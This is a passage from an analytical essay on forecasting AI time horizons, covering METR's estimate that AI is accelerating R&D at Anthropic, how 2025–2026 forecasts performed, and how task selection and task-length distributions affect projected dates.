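The better reason to expect acceleration is that AI now speeds up AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, with anything from 1.3 to three times plausible. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and METR says much of that evidence had several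 plausible interpretations.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates what it would take to double overall progress. Because progress comes from more computing power for training as well as better algorithms, algorithms would have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. If researchers' labour and computing power for experiments contribute equally to better algorithms, labour would have to become four to nine times as effective, the square of that speed-up. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten because each improvement is harder to find than the last. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times. Cotra had no access to the redacted evidence and calls the estimate very uncertain.

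If this feedback strengthens, doubling times should shorten further. However, simply halving METR's 3.6-month doubling time would be a mistake. METR's estimate of doubled progress covers the year to October 2026, so the measured horizons of public models may already include much of the effect. The measurement METR reports for that estimate is an internal version of an index that combines many benchmarks and does not measure task length in hours. The doubling time estimated from time horizons changed less, from 135 days in 2025 to about 110. A constant doubling time is therefore reasonable for projecting the next two or three doublings. For anything further ahead, a forecaster should show both a constant and a shortening doubling time, because the measured horizons are not enough to determine which is right.

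### How earlier forecasts did

The seven-month trend was too slow. On that trend, the one-hour horizon of early 2025 would have reached about eight hours by November 2026. Kinniment and colleagues found a horizon of 27 hours, which is 1.8 doublings higher and puts progress about a year ahead of the original trend, even though the new tasks are harder.

Some forecasts made in 2025 were too fast. ryan_greenblatt had thought an eight-hour horizon by August 2025 was possible, but GPT-5, released that month, reached two hours and 17 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6 passed eight hours about six months later. A commenter in the discussion thread *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) noted that the faster-than-exponential line in *AI 2027* showed an 80% horizon of four hours at the end of 2025. GPT-5's 80% horizon was 25 minutes. A model released in April 2026 reached 3.1 hours, so the line was about five months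 early.

Cotra's forecasts for 2026 show how much a few months of data can change an estimate. In January the longest measured horizon was about five hours. The trend since 2019 implied slightly under 20 hours by the end of the year, and Cotra raised this to a median of 24 because growth might have sped up. The 20th and 80th percentiles were 15 and 40 hours. In March, after Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, Cotra called the forecast much too conservative and guessed more than 100 hours by the end of the year.

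The measured 27 hours is close to Cotra's January median and far below the March guess. But the March guess was for tasks like those in METR's existing suite, and Cotra doubted that METR could build enough of them to measure such a long horizon. The new tasks are harder, so the same model could have a much longer horizon on the old kind. Going from 12 hours in February to 100 in December requires a doubling time of 3.6 months, the rate that METR later reported. So the revised forecast may have had the right growth rate, and most of the gap between 27 hours and 100 may come from the change of tasks.

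The AI Futures Project also moved its forecasts earlier in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026). Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human programmers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved by a similar amount. Kokotajlo had reduced his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to four, and of the 80% horizon such an AI would need from three years to one.

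On a simple exponential trend, the shorter doubling time has a larger effect than the lower required horizon. Reducing the required horizon by a factor of three saves 1.6 doublings, or about six months. Shortening each doubling by a month and a half saves 16 months, because the 80% horizon METR gives for Opus 4.6, 1.2 hours, has to double almost 11 times to reach a year of work. Kokotajlo and colleagues use a more complicated model, so these figures only indicate the relative size of the two changes.

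By August, the group was looking for measures other than time horizons, such as how much AI speeds up programmers and how fast AI companies' revenue grows. That month, the member who expected the fastest progress gave a 50% chance that an AI able to replace a company's researchers would arrive before 2029. In November, after METR's assessment of Anthropic, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that such an AI would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development.

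*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares a wider set of forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting world events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, as did Todd. Company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. This record is a reason to take short doubling times seriously, but the forecasts all cover the same 18-month burst of progress, so their errors are not independent.

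### A range that leaves out the tasks

Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026), in *The Customer Is the Builder*, project time horizons to study whether companies will start building software that they now buy. They fit a straight line to the logarithm of the leading models' horizons since 2023, which gives a doubling time of about 129 days. They extend the line to estimate when horizons will reach a working day, week, month and year. To get a range for each date, they resample the models 10,000 times, refit the line each time, and report the 5th to 95th percentiles.

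As Malo and colleagues state, this range reflects differences between models and leaves out uncertainty about METR's tasks. All the models attempted the same suite, so if its long tasks happen to be unusually easy for AI, every strong model's horizon is too long, and resampling the models will not reveal the error. Ten thousand repetitions make the percentiles more precise but add no information about other tasks.

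METR's March 2026 analysis found that the choice of tasks often makes a horizon uncertain by a factor of two in either direction, which is one doubling, or 4.2 months at Malo and colleagues' rate. If redrawing the models gave a date with a margin of three months either way, adding an independent task error of 4.2 months would widen the margin by about 70%, to 5.2 months.

This assumes that task error affects only the level of the trend, but the choice of tasks also affects its slope. When METR revised its suite in January, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although most of the tasks stayed the same. A projection from 12 hours to 167 takes 3.8 doublings, so the change in doubling time moves the projected date by another 4.2 months. METR had resampled tasks as well as runs to calculate its earlier interval of 129 to 211 days, so the interval was wide enough to include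 the new estimate, but only barely.

A better projection would resample the task families and models together, refit every success curve, and then refit the trend. METR publishes the data for this. The resulting range of forecasts would still not account for tasks longer than any in the suite, so the forecaster would also need to try several slopes for how difficulty rises with task length above 30 hours.

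### What depends on the tail

The date when a horizon reaches 167 hours does not depend on how common month-long tasks are in real work. Given the same measured horizons and doubling time, forecasters would predict September 2027 whether they expect real task lengths to follow a lognormal or a power law. The distribution of task lengths in the benchmark affects the date only indirectly, because having few long tasks tends to inflate the longest measured horizons.

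The tail matters when a forecaster converts a horizon into an amount of remaining human work. Under Tadepalli's power law with a sharp threshold, the remaining work's halving time is the horizon's doubling time divided by *k*. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, the halving time is 2.7 months for a *k* of 1.31 and 6.9 months for a *k* of 0.52. Under a lognormal, each halving takes less time than the last, so a steady exponential trend in horizons would look like accelerating automation.

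Faster-than-exponential projections can also depend on the tail. If horizons grow faster because agents take over AI research, the size of the speed-up depends on how many hours of that research are in tasks that agents can't do. A heavy tail would leave more of the research hours to people and make the speed-up smaller. Two forecasters who agree on every measured horizon could therefore project different horizons for 2028 because they disagree about the lengths of research tasks.
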